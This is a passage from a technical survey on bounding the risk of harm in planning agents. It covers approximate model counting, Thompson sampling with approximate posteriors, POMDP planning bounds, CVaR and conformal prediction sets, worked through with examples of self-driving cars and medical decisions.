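| Factor | Limit on harm, from safe scenarios | Limit on harm, from harmful scenarios |
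|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.969 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 0.092 | 0.0011 |
| 1.01 | 0.011 | 0.00101 |
| 1.001 | 0.002 | 0.001001 |

Estimating the probability of the harmful scenarios to within a factor of 2 is as good as estimating the probability of the safe ones to within a factor of 1.001. But the search for a plan cannot simply switch from one estimate to the other.

For an "at least" condition, the solver looks for a plan x and a scenario y that satisfies the parity constraints. Both are things to find, so a single satisfiability question can ask for them together. An "at most" condition requires a plan for which no harmful scenario satisfies the constraints:

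there is an x such that, for every y, either y is harmless under x or y violates a parity constraint.

A satisfiability question has no "for every". If the solver were given only the formula after "for every y", it could choose y too, so even a very dangerous plan would pass as long as one scenario was harmless. If all such two-level statements could be translated into single satisfiability questions of polynomial size, NP would equal a class that most theorists believe is larger.

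Solvers for two-level statements exist. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses such statements to find policies that reach a required value under every permitted setting of a second group of variables. A planner with such a solver could run the majority vote on harmful scenarios directly, but each query would be harder than an ordinary satisfiability problem.

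In XOR-SMC, Li and colleagues handle upper limits differently, by replacing "at most 2^q harmful scenarios" with "at least |Y| − 2^q harmless ones", where |Y| is the total number of scenarios. The two statements are equivalent when the counts are exact, but after the replacement the constant factor applies to the number of harmless scenarios, which is why the limits in the middle column are weak.

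Negating a switch does not enforce an upper limit on a probability either. XOR-SMC's theorem covers a relaxed problem in which a true switch implies that the count reaches its threshold, but a false switch does not imply that the count stays below it. A formula that requires the switch for high risk to be false therefore places no limit on the risk, because the solver can set the switch to false under any plan.

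XOR-SMOO only maximises. In its supply-chain test, the solver can limit route length exactly because route length involves no uncertainty. For probabilistic constraints, Li and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the objective. A penalty discourages harm but does not enforce a limit, and a multiplicative guarantee does not carry over to a benefit minus a penalty.

### Proposing an action and then bounding its harm

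An agent can avoid the two-level question by separating the search from the safety check. It first proposes an action by any method, even one without guarantees, then fixes that action and estimates the number of harmful scenarios with an approximate counter. Because only the hidden variables remain, the check doesn't need a union bound over all possible plans or thousands of joined copies.

*Approximate Model Counting* (2023) cites Stockmeyer's result that a number of NP-oracle calls proportional to log n is both necessary and sufficient for an (ε, δ) guarantee on such a count. It proves that this many calls are still necessary when the oracle also returns solutions, as real solvers do.

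Suppose all scenarios are equally likely and the counter has a tolerance of ε = 0.4. The agent multiplies the estimated probability of harm by 1.4 to get an upper bound, and accepts the action if the bound is below 0.002. If the true probability of harm is 0.001, the estimate is at most 0.0014 and the bound is at most 0.00196, so the agent accepts the action unless the counter fails. If the agent conditions on observations, the probability is a ratio of two counts, and the counter needs a tolerance of about 0.18 for the same result.

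The agent may have to check several actions, and each check adds a chance of error. If the i-th check is allowed a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), the total is at most δ however many checks the agent runs. With δ = 0.01, the hundredth check is allowed a failure probability of about one in a million, which takes only a few times as many counting rounds as the first check. Each check needs fresh random bits, and repeating a check on a rejected action must count as a new check.

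Proving that an action is dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe, because a counter whose solver runs out of time can still give a lower bound on the probability of harm but not an upper bound. After a time-out, the agent therefore has to treat the action as unsafe.

With this procedure, the probability that the agent ever accepts an action above the limit is at most δ, but the accepted action may be far from the best one. The agent may also reject every action it proposes, even if a safe one exists. It then needs a fallback, such as stopping the car, whose risk it has already bounded.

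## Sequences of decisions based on approximate beliefs

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Suppose each decision relies on an estimate whose guarantee fails one time in a million. By the union bound, the chance that at least one guarantee fails during the hour is at most 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6%. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 3.5%, so the bound is nearly tight in that case. Over a year of driving an hour a day, the bound is about 13, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

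If the number of decisions in a trip is known in advance, the car can divide a total failure probability δ evenly among them. Otherwise it can allow step t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), the same schedule as for repeated safety checks. Since 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the allowances for the first t steps add up to δ(1 − 1/(t + 1)), which is always less than δ. With δ = 0.01, the 36,000th estimate is allowed a failure probability of 7.7 × 10⁻¹², and meeting that limit takes only 4.4 times as many simulations as the first estimate needs.

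If each estimate uses fresh random bits, an (ε, δ) guarantee still applies even when earlier errors have influenced which situations the car gets into. An average-case guarantee for a neural network may no longer apply, because the car's decisions can change the mix of queries.

Errors within the guarantee take more computation to control. If every decision loses at most 2ε in expected utility, including its effect on later opportunities, then 36,000 decisions lose at most 72,000ε. Keeping that total below 1 requires an ε below 0.000014. For a quantity between 0 and 1, plain simulation then needs about 41 billion runs per estimate.

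One might hope that an agent that learns from experience would do better than this, because its uncertainty shrinks as it collects data.

### Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for learning while acting. At each step the agent picks one of several actions and receives a random reward, and each action has a fixed but unknown mean reward. Thompson sampling keeps a posterior over these means. At each step it draws one set of means from the posterior and takes the action with the highest mean in that draw. If an action has a 30% posterior chance of being the best, the agent therefore has a 30% chance of choosing it at that step, and it explores less as it becomes more certain.

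With exact posteriors and standard assumptions, the total regret over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether this still holds if the agent samples from an approximation Q whose distance from the posterior P stays below a small constant ε at every step. They measured distance by the α-divergence,

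D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence from Q to P, which variational inference minimises. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence from P to Q. Phan and colleagues proved with two counterexamples that regret can grow in proportion to T for every value of α.

The first applies when α is above 0. There are two actions, and action 1 is better. The approximation divides the posterior density by a constant c, slightly above 1, wherever action 1 has the higher mean, and moves the freed probability to the region where action 2 has the higher mean. The agent then takes action 1 with probability at most 1/c, however much data it has. At α = 1 the divergence is at most ln c, so limiting the divergence to 0.01 still allows the agent to take the worse action about 1% of the time forever. If the two means differ by 0.1, the regret is about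 0.001 per step. When the number of steps grows a thousandfold, so does the total regret, while the √T limit grows only about 32-fold.

This construction fails when α is 0 or below. The KL divergence from Q to P becomes large when Q gives noticeable probability to something that is almost impossible under P. Once the posterior probability that action 2 is better falls below about 0.0016, the divergence would exceed 0.01 if an agent still took action 2 in 1% of steps.

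In the second counterexample, which applies when α is below 1, the agent explores too little. Suppose a driver can take a road with an unknown average travel time, or the same road with a shortcut that saves or adds an unknown amount of time. If the two unknowns are independent, the driver learns nothing about the shortcut by driving the ordinary road. Let the prior probability that the ordinary road is better be 0.99. The approximation removes the other 1% and rescales the rest, so the driver never tries the shortcut. The KL divergence from Q to P is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and it stays at that value because the driver never collects the data that would change the posterior. If the shortcut is better, the driver loses the full difference in travel time on every trip.

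Ignoring a 1% possibility would hardly matter for a single trip, but exact Thompson sampling would try the shortcut about once in 100 trips and eventually learn that it is better.

Forced exploration fixes the second problem. At step t the agent picks an action at random with a probability that goes to zero but sums to infinity over all steps, such as 1/t. Over 36,000 steps this adds about 11 random choices on average. The agent tries every action infinitely often, so the posterior concentrates on the best one. If α is 0 or below, any constant limit on the divergence then forces the approximation to concentrate on that action too, and Phan and colleagues prove that the regret grows more slowly than T. For α above 0 the first counterexample remains, because exploration does not remove the 1% of wrong choices.

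Strictly, their theorem does not cover the priors in the second counterexample. It assumes either independent normal priors or a positive density over a whole rectangle of possible means, and in both cases one action's mean carries some information about the difference. The argument should still work whenever trying both actions often enough identifies the better one. More seriously, the theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the regret after any particular number of steps. Random choices may also be unacceptable if one action is dangerous.

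The simulations agree with the theory. In a two-action problem with means of 0.6 and 0.5, one approximation multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 and another multiplied them by 0.3. Both had more regret than exact sampling over 100 steps. Forced exploration reduced regret for the narrow approximation but not for the wide one. It also reduced regret for the mean-field approximation in a test with 50 actions. Phan and colleagues leave open whether approximate Thompson sampling is better than bandit methods that need no posterior.

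### Beliefs about a hidden state

In a bandit problem the unknown means stay fixed. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the hidden state changes over time and the agent's actions can affect it. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and updates it after each action a and observation z:

b′(x′) ∝ P(z given x′) × Σ over x of P(x′ given x, a) b(x).

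Suppose a car assigns probability 0.1 to a pedestrian being behind a parked van. In each step, a pedestrian who is there stays with probability 0.9, and one arrives at an empty spot with probability 0.05. Before the next observation, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The car's sensor detects a pedestrian who is there with probability 0.8 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1. A detection raises the probability to 0.108/(0.108 + 0.0865) = 0.56, and no detection lowers it to 0.034.

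To plan, the agent builds a tree that branches on each action it could take and each observation it could then receive. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the beliefs it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from there. With 3 actions and 10 observations, a tree ten steps deep has 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, final beliefs. Each belief may also cover a very large number of states.

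Practical planners therefore approximate twice. They sample a limited number of observations, and they replace each belief with a set of weighted sample states called particles. To update the belief, the planner moves every particle according to the model and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observation in its new state. Lim and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under certain conditions, the values in this particle version approximate those in the true POMDP. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees*, prove an explicit bound under the same conditions. In its risk-neutral form, for a fixed policy and with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in value is at most

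C × d × G × ε.

C is the range of the cost per step. G is 1 + γ + … + γᴰ for a discount factor γ and D further steps, which equals the total number of steps, D + 1, if there is no discounting. The error ε falls roughly as d/√N, where N is the number of particles. The constant d is the largest factor by which the observations raise the probability of any state compared with a forecast that ignores them, so it limits how much they can concentrate the belief.

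The number of states does not appear in the bound, but a large d can require a very large number of particles. For ten steps with costs between 0 and 1, no discounting and δ = 0.01, keeping the error in the total cost to at most 1 requires about 160,000 particles if d is 2 and 127 million if d is 10. A robot that narrows its location down to a thousandth of the possible area has a d of about 1,000. Doubling the number of steps at a fixed d requires more than four times as many particles, and d usually grows as well because the observations accumulate. The theorem also assumes that particles move independently and that the planner never replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones, although many practical filters do this.

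Sampling the tree adds a second error. With 3 actions and costs between 0 and 1, Pariente and Indelman's bound for planning three steps ahead requires about 1,700 sampled observations per action to get within 0.5 with 99% confidence. The tree then contains about 130 billion beliefs. Planners that run in real time use far smaller trees, for which these bounds are uninformative.

### Bounds from the part of the tree left out

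In *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees*, Barenboim and Indelman avoid the failure probability by tracking what the tree omits. Their method applies to POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations, and it needs the model's actual probabilities, whereas many planners need only a simulator. The planner includes only some of the states and observations, then adds up the probability of the paths it has kept.

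The rewards on a path that the tree omits could take any possible value. If rewards lie between −R and R and the retained paths have total probability m_t after t steps, a policy's value computed from the tree is wrong by at most R times the sum of (1 − m_t) over the remaining steps. To bound the optimal value, the planner computes upper and lower limits for every action at each node, then uses the largest upper limit and the largest lower limit as the limits for that node.

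Suppose a car compares braking and steering over three steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. For braking, the tree gives a value of 1.2 and covers 95% of the probability at the second step and 90% at the third. The omitted paths can change the value by at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the true value lies between 1.05 and 1.35. For steering, the tree gives 0.7 but covers only 80% and 70%, so the true value lies between 0.2 and 1.2. The intervals overlap, so steering might still be better. If the planner then expands the steering branch to cover 90% and 85%, and the computed value becomes 0.65, the new interval is 0.4 to 0.9. This is entirely below the interval for braking, so braking is certainly better, although neither value is known exactly.

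The bounds are valid whenever the planner stops, and the interval between them shrinks to zero as the tree approaches the full problem. The planner can expand the tree where it matters most by following the action with the highest upper limit and the observation with the widest interval. But if each step has a million equally likely observations, a tree with a thousand of them covers 0.1% of the probability, and the interval is almost as wide as at the start. Rare catastrophes also widen the interval. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, omitting 0.1% of the probability at one step adds 1 to the possible error in each direction. Particle bounds do not need to cover most of the probability, but they hold only with probability 1 − δ.

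### Upper bounds from extra information

The value of any policy is a lower bound on the best possible value, and an agent can estimate that policy's value by simulation. An upper bound is harder to find because it must hold for every policy. The usual approach is to imagine that the agent gets extra information, which cannot reduce the value of acting optimally.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. The hidden state is X or Y with equal probability, and a correct guess earns 1. The agent can also wait, after which the state switches with probability 0.2, but the agent never observes anything. Waiting therefore doesn't help, and the true value is 0.5. If the agent could see the state after waiting, it would always guess correctly and earn 0.95 at a discount factor of 0.95. The standard "fast informed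 bound" assumes that the agent learns the state one step late. The agent then knows what the state was before it waited and guesses correctly with probability 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Krale and colleagues delay the information by two steps, which lowers the bound to 0.68 × 0.95², or about 0.61.

They tighten it further using the fact that the value of a belief is never higher than the average value of the beliefs that mix to form it. Any valid mixture gives an upper bound, but some give lower bounds than others. Finding the best mixture is slow, so one version chooses the mixture of the most uncertain beliefs instead. In the guessing game, this gives a bound of exactly 0.5. The table compares the bounds on several benchmarks with the best value that an existing solver, SARSOP, achieved within 20 minutes.

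| Benchmark | Value achieved | One-step delay | Two-step delay | Uncertain mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tiger (2 states) | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| RockSample (about 13,000 states) | 20.9 | 28.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Hallway2 (92 states) | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

SARSOP narrows the upper and lower limits as it runs, and starting from a tighter upper limit can save time. On a maintenance problem with 16 states, starting from the two-step bound cut the running time from 616 to 106 seconds. But on the hardest of nine larger problems, the gap between the limits after an hour was still 1.35 times the lower limit with the two-step bound, compared with 1.56 times with the standard start.

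*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) bounds the value of each action by changing what the agent observes at some points in the planning tree. Making the agent ignore its observations at those points cannot improve its performance, which gives a lower limit on the value, and showing it the true state cannot worsen its performance, which gives an upper limit. Both versions have fewer branches to evaluate. With 3 actions and 10 observations, a full four-step tree has 810,000 final beliefs, while a tree without observations has 81.

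When one action's lower limit is above every other action's upper limit, that action is optimal in the original problem. Otherwise the planner restores the observations at some points and recomputes the limits. They get tighter each time and equal the exact values after finitely many rounds.

A sampled tree only estimates these limits. For L steps, Kong and Indelman prove that the error in each estimate at the root is at most λL(L − 1)/2, except with probability at most

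2|A| (|A|C)ᴸ e^(−Cλ²/(2V²)),

where |A| is the number of actions, V the largest possible value, and C the smaller of the number of particles and the number of sampled observations. The planner must widen every interval by this error before comparing actions. The bound concerns the particle version of the problem, so a guarantee for the real one also has to include the particle error.

In a navigation task with noisy location signals, the simplified planner took 21 seconds for ten steps instead of 346, a 16.7-fold speed-up. The average returns were 12.50 and 12.64. A second planner matched its baseline's quality in 0.05 seconds instead of 2.5, a 50-fold speed-up, but Kong and Indelman prove only that its estimates converge as computing time grows.

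The agent can also safely decide its next action before it sees the next observation if the same action is optimal after every observation in a chosen set, such as the four most likely ones. If it observes something outside the set, it plans again. The limits on the later action's value include the ratio of the smallest to the largest observation probability. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, the lower limit shrinks to a quarter and the upper limit grows fourfold. With two steps, the factor is 16. In a tunnel test, the agent could skip planning in 24% of steps, with an average return of 231.3 compared with 235.7.

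### Why averages hide bad states

All the planners so far maximise an average over the belief. When the car's belief in a pedestrian is 0.034, suppose that driving on costs 100 if there is one and nothing otherwise, while slowing down always costs 5. The average cost of driving on is 3.4, so the car drives on, although one of the two states it considers possible is disastrous. If the costs captured everything that matters, this would be the right choice. A designer who wants more caution can replace this average with CVaR, the average over the worst share r of outcomes:

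CVaR_r(X) = min over w of (w + E[max(X − w, 0)]/r).

When r = 0.1, the worst tenth of the belief contains all of the 0.034 probability, so the CVaR of driving on is 100 × 0.034/0.1 = 34. The car therefore slows down. When r = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

In a sequence of decisions, the most direct approach is to apply CVaR to the total cost, but the planner must then track the whole distribution of totals. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, January 2026) instead applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next belief. With r = 0.1, three steps can put all the weight on outcomes with a combined probability of one in a thousand.

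This repeated focus on rare outcomes makes the values hard to estimate. The error bound is proportional to the sum of (H − k)/rᵏ for k from 0 to H − 1, where H is the number of steps. For ten steps, the sum is 55 at r = 1 but about 1.2 billion at r = 0.1, which is too large for any feasible amount of sampling to offset.

In tests on two benchmarks with r = 0.1, planners that used iterated CVaR reduced it by 17% to 51% compared with ordinary planners. However, the evaluation sampled only five beliefs per step, so the CVaR estimate is the worst of the five, and 59% of such sets of five contain nothing from the worst tenth. The comparison suggests that these planners behave more cautiously, but it does not measure the true tail risk accurately.

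In their September paper, Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR only to the immediate cost, over the states in the current belief, and average over the future as usual. Any ordinary planner can then use the new cost without being modified. Since the planner computes this cost directly from the particles, the error from sampling the tree does not depend on r. The particle error is multiplied by 1/r only once, instead of once per step. In the ten-step example with d = 2, this raises the required number of particles from 160,000 to 19 million at r = 0.1.

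The experiments used 200 particles, and the bound in that example is uninformative at that number. The table shows the average number of dangerous events per episode for three versions of the POMCPOW planner, each run for 500 episodes.

| Task | Ordinary average | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark (navigation past obstacles) | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Push (moving an object past an obstacle) | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
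| LaserTag (pursuit with danger zones) | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan (avoiding ghosts) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

LaserTag is the clearest example of how an average can hide the risk of a large loss. Each step in a danger zone earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so the ordinary planner gains nothing on average by staying out.

Caution about immediate cost lowered the success rate in the Push task, where the object has to pass close to the obstacle. The planner with CVaR of immediate cost reached the goal in 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for the ordinary planner and 71% for iterated CVaR. The researchers tuned every planner to minimise the CVaR of immediate costs, which may have favoured the planner designed for that measure.

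Neither form of CVaR enforces a limit on the probability of harm. Limiting the immediate cost at each step also does not control the total, because small risks can add up over a long trip, just as failure probabilities can.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

With a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, a planner could in principle evaluate the whole tree. With discounting, a finite tree is enough to approximate the value. For example, if the discount factor is 0.95 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 149 steps add less than 0.01 to the value.

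Without a time limit or a discount, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every model. One is whether any policy can avoid all bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if such a policy exists, so does one with finite memory. An algorithm can check any given finite-memory controller in polynomial time, because the controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain. A program that checks all controllers in order of size will therefore eventually find one that meets the threshold if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

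In one of their examples, a robot sees only the colour of its grid cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A controller with four memory states moves right three times and then goes back and forth between safe cells. The robot stays safe forever if those first three moves succeed, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. To search for such controllers, their method uses a sampling-based planner to choose actions in various situations, builds a small controller that matches those choices, and passes it to a model checker. The planner needs no guarantee because the model checker verifies the controller before anyone uses it.

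The best long-run average reward is even harder to determine. Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute or even approximate it for all POMDPs. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) shows that approximation becomes possible if, at every step, the agent has some chance of learning the exact state. The proof compares two copies of the process that start from different beliefs. Once the second copy reaches a state that was revealed in the first, both can continue in the same way, so the starting belief matters less and less to the average.

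Approximating the value of these "revealing" POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be done in exponential time, but no polynomial-time algorithm exists. This holds even if P equals NP, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is equally hard for any permitted error below 1/2, because the proof constructs models whose value is either 0 or 1.

Approximation algorithms also exist for models that have no observations and whose long-run average does not depend on the starting state, and for POMDPs that satisfy a Doeblin condition, which ensures that the belief regularly loses its dependence on the past. A sensor that reports either the exact state or nothing makes a POMDP revealing, but a sensor whose readings are always noisy may never reveal the state.

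## Safe actions from calibrated prediction sets

Many systems rely on a neural network that returns predictions and have no explicit model whose probabilities an algorithm could bound. Conformal prediction gives guarantees for such systems without requiring the predictions to be accurate. It measures the predictor's errors on past cases with known outcomes, then uses these errors to turn each new prediction into a set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

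### From a prediction to a set

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Split conformal prediction, the common version of conformal prediction, needs n past cases that the developers did not use for training.

1. The developers choose a score for how badly an outcome fits the prediction, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
2. They compute the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the results.
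3. For a permitted failure rate α, they take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, the set consists of every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the prediction set is a circle of that radius around the predicted position.

The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor, so a poor one might give a circle of 4 metres, but its coverage, the probability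 that the set contains the true outcome, is still at least 90%.

This 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for independent cases without ties, the coverage of a single calibration set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. Using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets, but makes the circle larger.

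### Choosing by the worst outcome in the set

An agent can find the lowest utility of each action over the outcomes in the set C(x), then take the action for which this is highest:

a(x) = argmax over a of min over y in C(x) of u(a, y).

The agent chooses the action whose minimum utility over the prediction set is highest, and that minimum is the action's floor. The agent gets at least the floor whenever the set contains the true outcome, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

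Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, apply this max-min rule to chest X-rays with the following utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the lowest utilities of the four actions are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the doctor orders more tests, the action whose lowest utility is 7. If the set contains only COVID-19, the doctor chooses quarantine, which has a utility of 10.

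Kiyani and colleagues prove two results about when the max-min rule is optimal. In the first, the agent knows only the sets and their overall coverage, with α below 0.5. No rule then has a better guarantee across all data distributions with that coverage, because the worst distribution can put all its probability on one kind of case and on the worst outcome in that case's set. Other rules can match the max-min rule, however. For example, ordering more tests for every patient has a floor of at least 4. If any patient's set contains "normal" and another condition, the max-min floor for that patient is also 4, so the two rules have the same guarantee.

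The second result concerns agents that care about value at risk, the highest utility level that they reach with probability at least 1 − α. Any policy with utility floors that hold with at least this probability defines a set for each case, containing the outcomes in which the policy's action reaches its floor. These sets have the required coverage, and the max-min rule applied to them has floors at least as high. The agent therefore loses nothing by using prediction sets, provided they are designed for its utilities. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates the best sets from a predictor's probabilities and calibrates a single parameter so that the coverage guarantee holds even if those probabilities are wrong.

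In an X-ray test, choosing the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated model led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this share to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation test, the same method with α = 0.05 cut recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2 by 75% and lowered average utility by 15%.

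Value at risk does not depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are. In the earlier overtaking example, a safe pass has utility 1, a collision −50 and yielding 0. If the collision probability is 0.05 and α is 0.1, the set can leave out the collision. Under the max-min rule, the car then overtakes because the worst outcome in the set has utility 1, although the expected utility is −1.55. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes a rule that also gives weight α to the worst outcome outside the set, if it is worse than those inside. Overtaking then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so the car yields.

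### Rare situations and tiny failure rates

Coverage is an average over cases. If 2% of journeys take place on ice, prediction sets that never contain the true outcome on ice but contain it 92% of the time elsewhere have 90.2% coverage overall.

Designing sets to maximise the average floor can concentrate failures in the difficult cases. Suppose that α is 0.05 and 95% of patients have an obvious condition, while the other 5% are equally likely to have any of the four. If the sets for that 5% include all four conditions, their floor is 4 and the average floor over all patients is 9.7. Listing only one condition for each of them raises the average to 10. The floor then fails for three quarters of them, but the overall failure rate is only 3.75%, within the 5% limit.

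A guarantee for every individual case would solve this, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that it is impossible without further assumptions, unless the prediction intervals have infinite expected length. When features are continuous, a new case almost never matches an old one exactly, so outcomes could behave differently in a tiny region around the new case that the calibration data missed.

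The simplest way to guarantee coverage for each group is to calibrate each one separately. Getting 99 calibration scores for icy journeys takes about 5,000 randomly chosen journeys. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) obtains exact coverage for any finite collection of groups, including overlapping ones such as journeys on ice and journeys at night, by adding some randomness to the sets. But the developers have to name the groups in advance, and smaller groups need more data or wider sets.

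A group can also depend on the outcome, as *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. For example, developers can calibrate the threshold for "cuts in" using only situations in which the other car did cut in. With α = 0.01, the set then includes "cuts in" in at least 99% of such situations. Under the max-min rule, the car yields whenever the set includes "cuts in", so it overtakes in at most 1% of these dangerous situations. If the predictor can't tell dangerous situations from safe ones, the car will also yield in nearly all the safe ones.

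Very small failure rates require a lot of data. When α is below 1/(n + 1), the set has to contain every possible outcome, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes. A failure rate of 0.01 needs at least 99 recorded cut-ins, and one in a million needs 999,999. With the minimum number, the threshold is the highest score in the data, so a single odd case can make the sets too large to be useful. The developers must also fix α before they see the sets, because the guarantee no longer holds if an agent keeps lowering the confidence level until the set permits its preferred action.

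### When actions change the data

So far we have assumed that the agent's action does not affect the outcome, but a pedestrian may stop if the car speeds up. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a separate set for each action and compares the worst utility in each. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because an action looks better when its set wrongly leaves out a bad outcome. With five actions, if each set has a failure rate of 0.02, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.1. Calibrating these sets is difficult if past drivers sped up only when it looked safe, because those cases are not exchangeable with a new one.

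Decisions can also change the population a system is later used on. If only the mix of cases changes, developers can reweight the calibration data, but they need to know how much more or less common each kind of case has become. Without reweighting, methods designed for an unchanging mix may lose even their average coverage, according to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026).

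The feedback is harder to handle when the outcomes themselves respond to the predictor. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies systems that developers retrain until the predictor stops changing. It measures the strength of the feedback by a number L. Changing the predictor by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most Ld in total variation.

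In their lending example, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above a threshold between 0 and 1, and a loan changes the probability of default by λ. If the density of applicants is at most B at any score, moving the threshold by d changes the decision for at most a fraction Bd of applicants, so L = λB. With λ = 0.3, L is 0.3 if scores are spread evenly (B = 1) and 0.9 if applicants cluster around the threshold so that B = 3.

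When L is below 1, the final predictor can achieve coverage, but the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is about twice as much data for L = 0.3 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. If retraining stops at a distance ε from the final predictor, coverage falls by at most Lε.

When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without sometimes returning the set of all outcomes. The proof uses two environments, one where the true default rate is always slightly above the predicted rate and one where it is always slightly below. They are almost impossible to tell apart from a limited sample, but repeated retraining drives the default rate close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second. A set that leaves out either outcome therefore fails to provide coverage in one of them.

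### Adjusting decisions as losses arrive

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop exchangeability altogether and adjust the decisions directly, without building sets. A number λ controls how aggressive the agent is. After each step, the agent observes its loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and updates

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)),

where ε is the target average loss and η the size of the adjustment. A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below it makes the agent bolder.

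If we add up the updates over T steps, the average loss equals ε + (λ(1) − λ(T + 1))/(ηT). It can therefore stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. The proof assumes that below some level λ_safe, the average loss over any K steps is at most ε, so λ cannot fall more than Kη below that level. The average loss is then at most

ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/T.

With ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, K = 5 and a starting point 1 above the safe level, the limit is 0.065 after 1,000 steps and 0.0504 after 36,000. It holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses.

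The bound applies only to the average loss, so a car that drove perfectly in 95% of steps and crashed in the other 5% would meet a target of 0.05. The agent learns only after losses occur, so developers need to base the loss on a warning sign, such as closeness to pedestrians, rather than on collisions. There may be no safe level to fall back on, and the method does not guarantee useful performance.

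Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy junction among pedestrians recorded on video. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| Avoids prediction sets (three settings) | 24.7–27.2 s | yes | 0.08–0.80 m |
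| Conformal controller, slowest adjustment | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m |
| Conformal controller, three faster settings | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.12–1.27 m |
| Most cautious | never arrives | no | 2.27 m |

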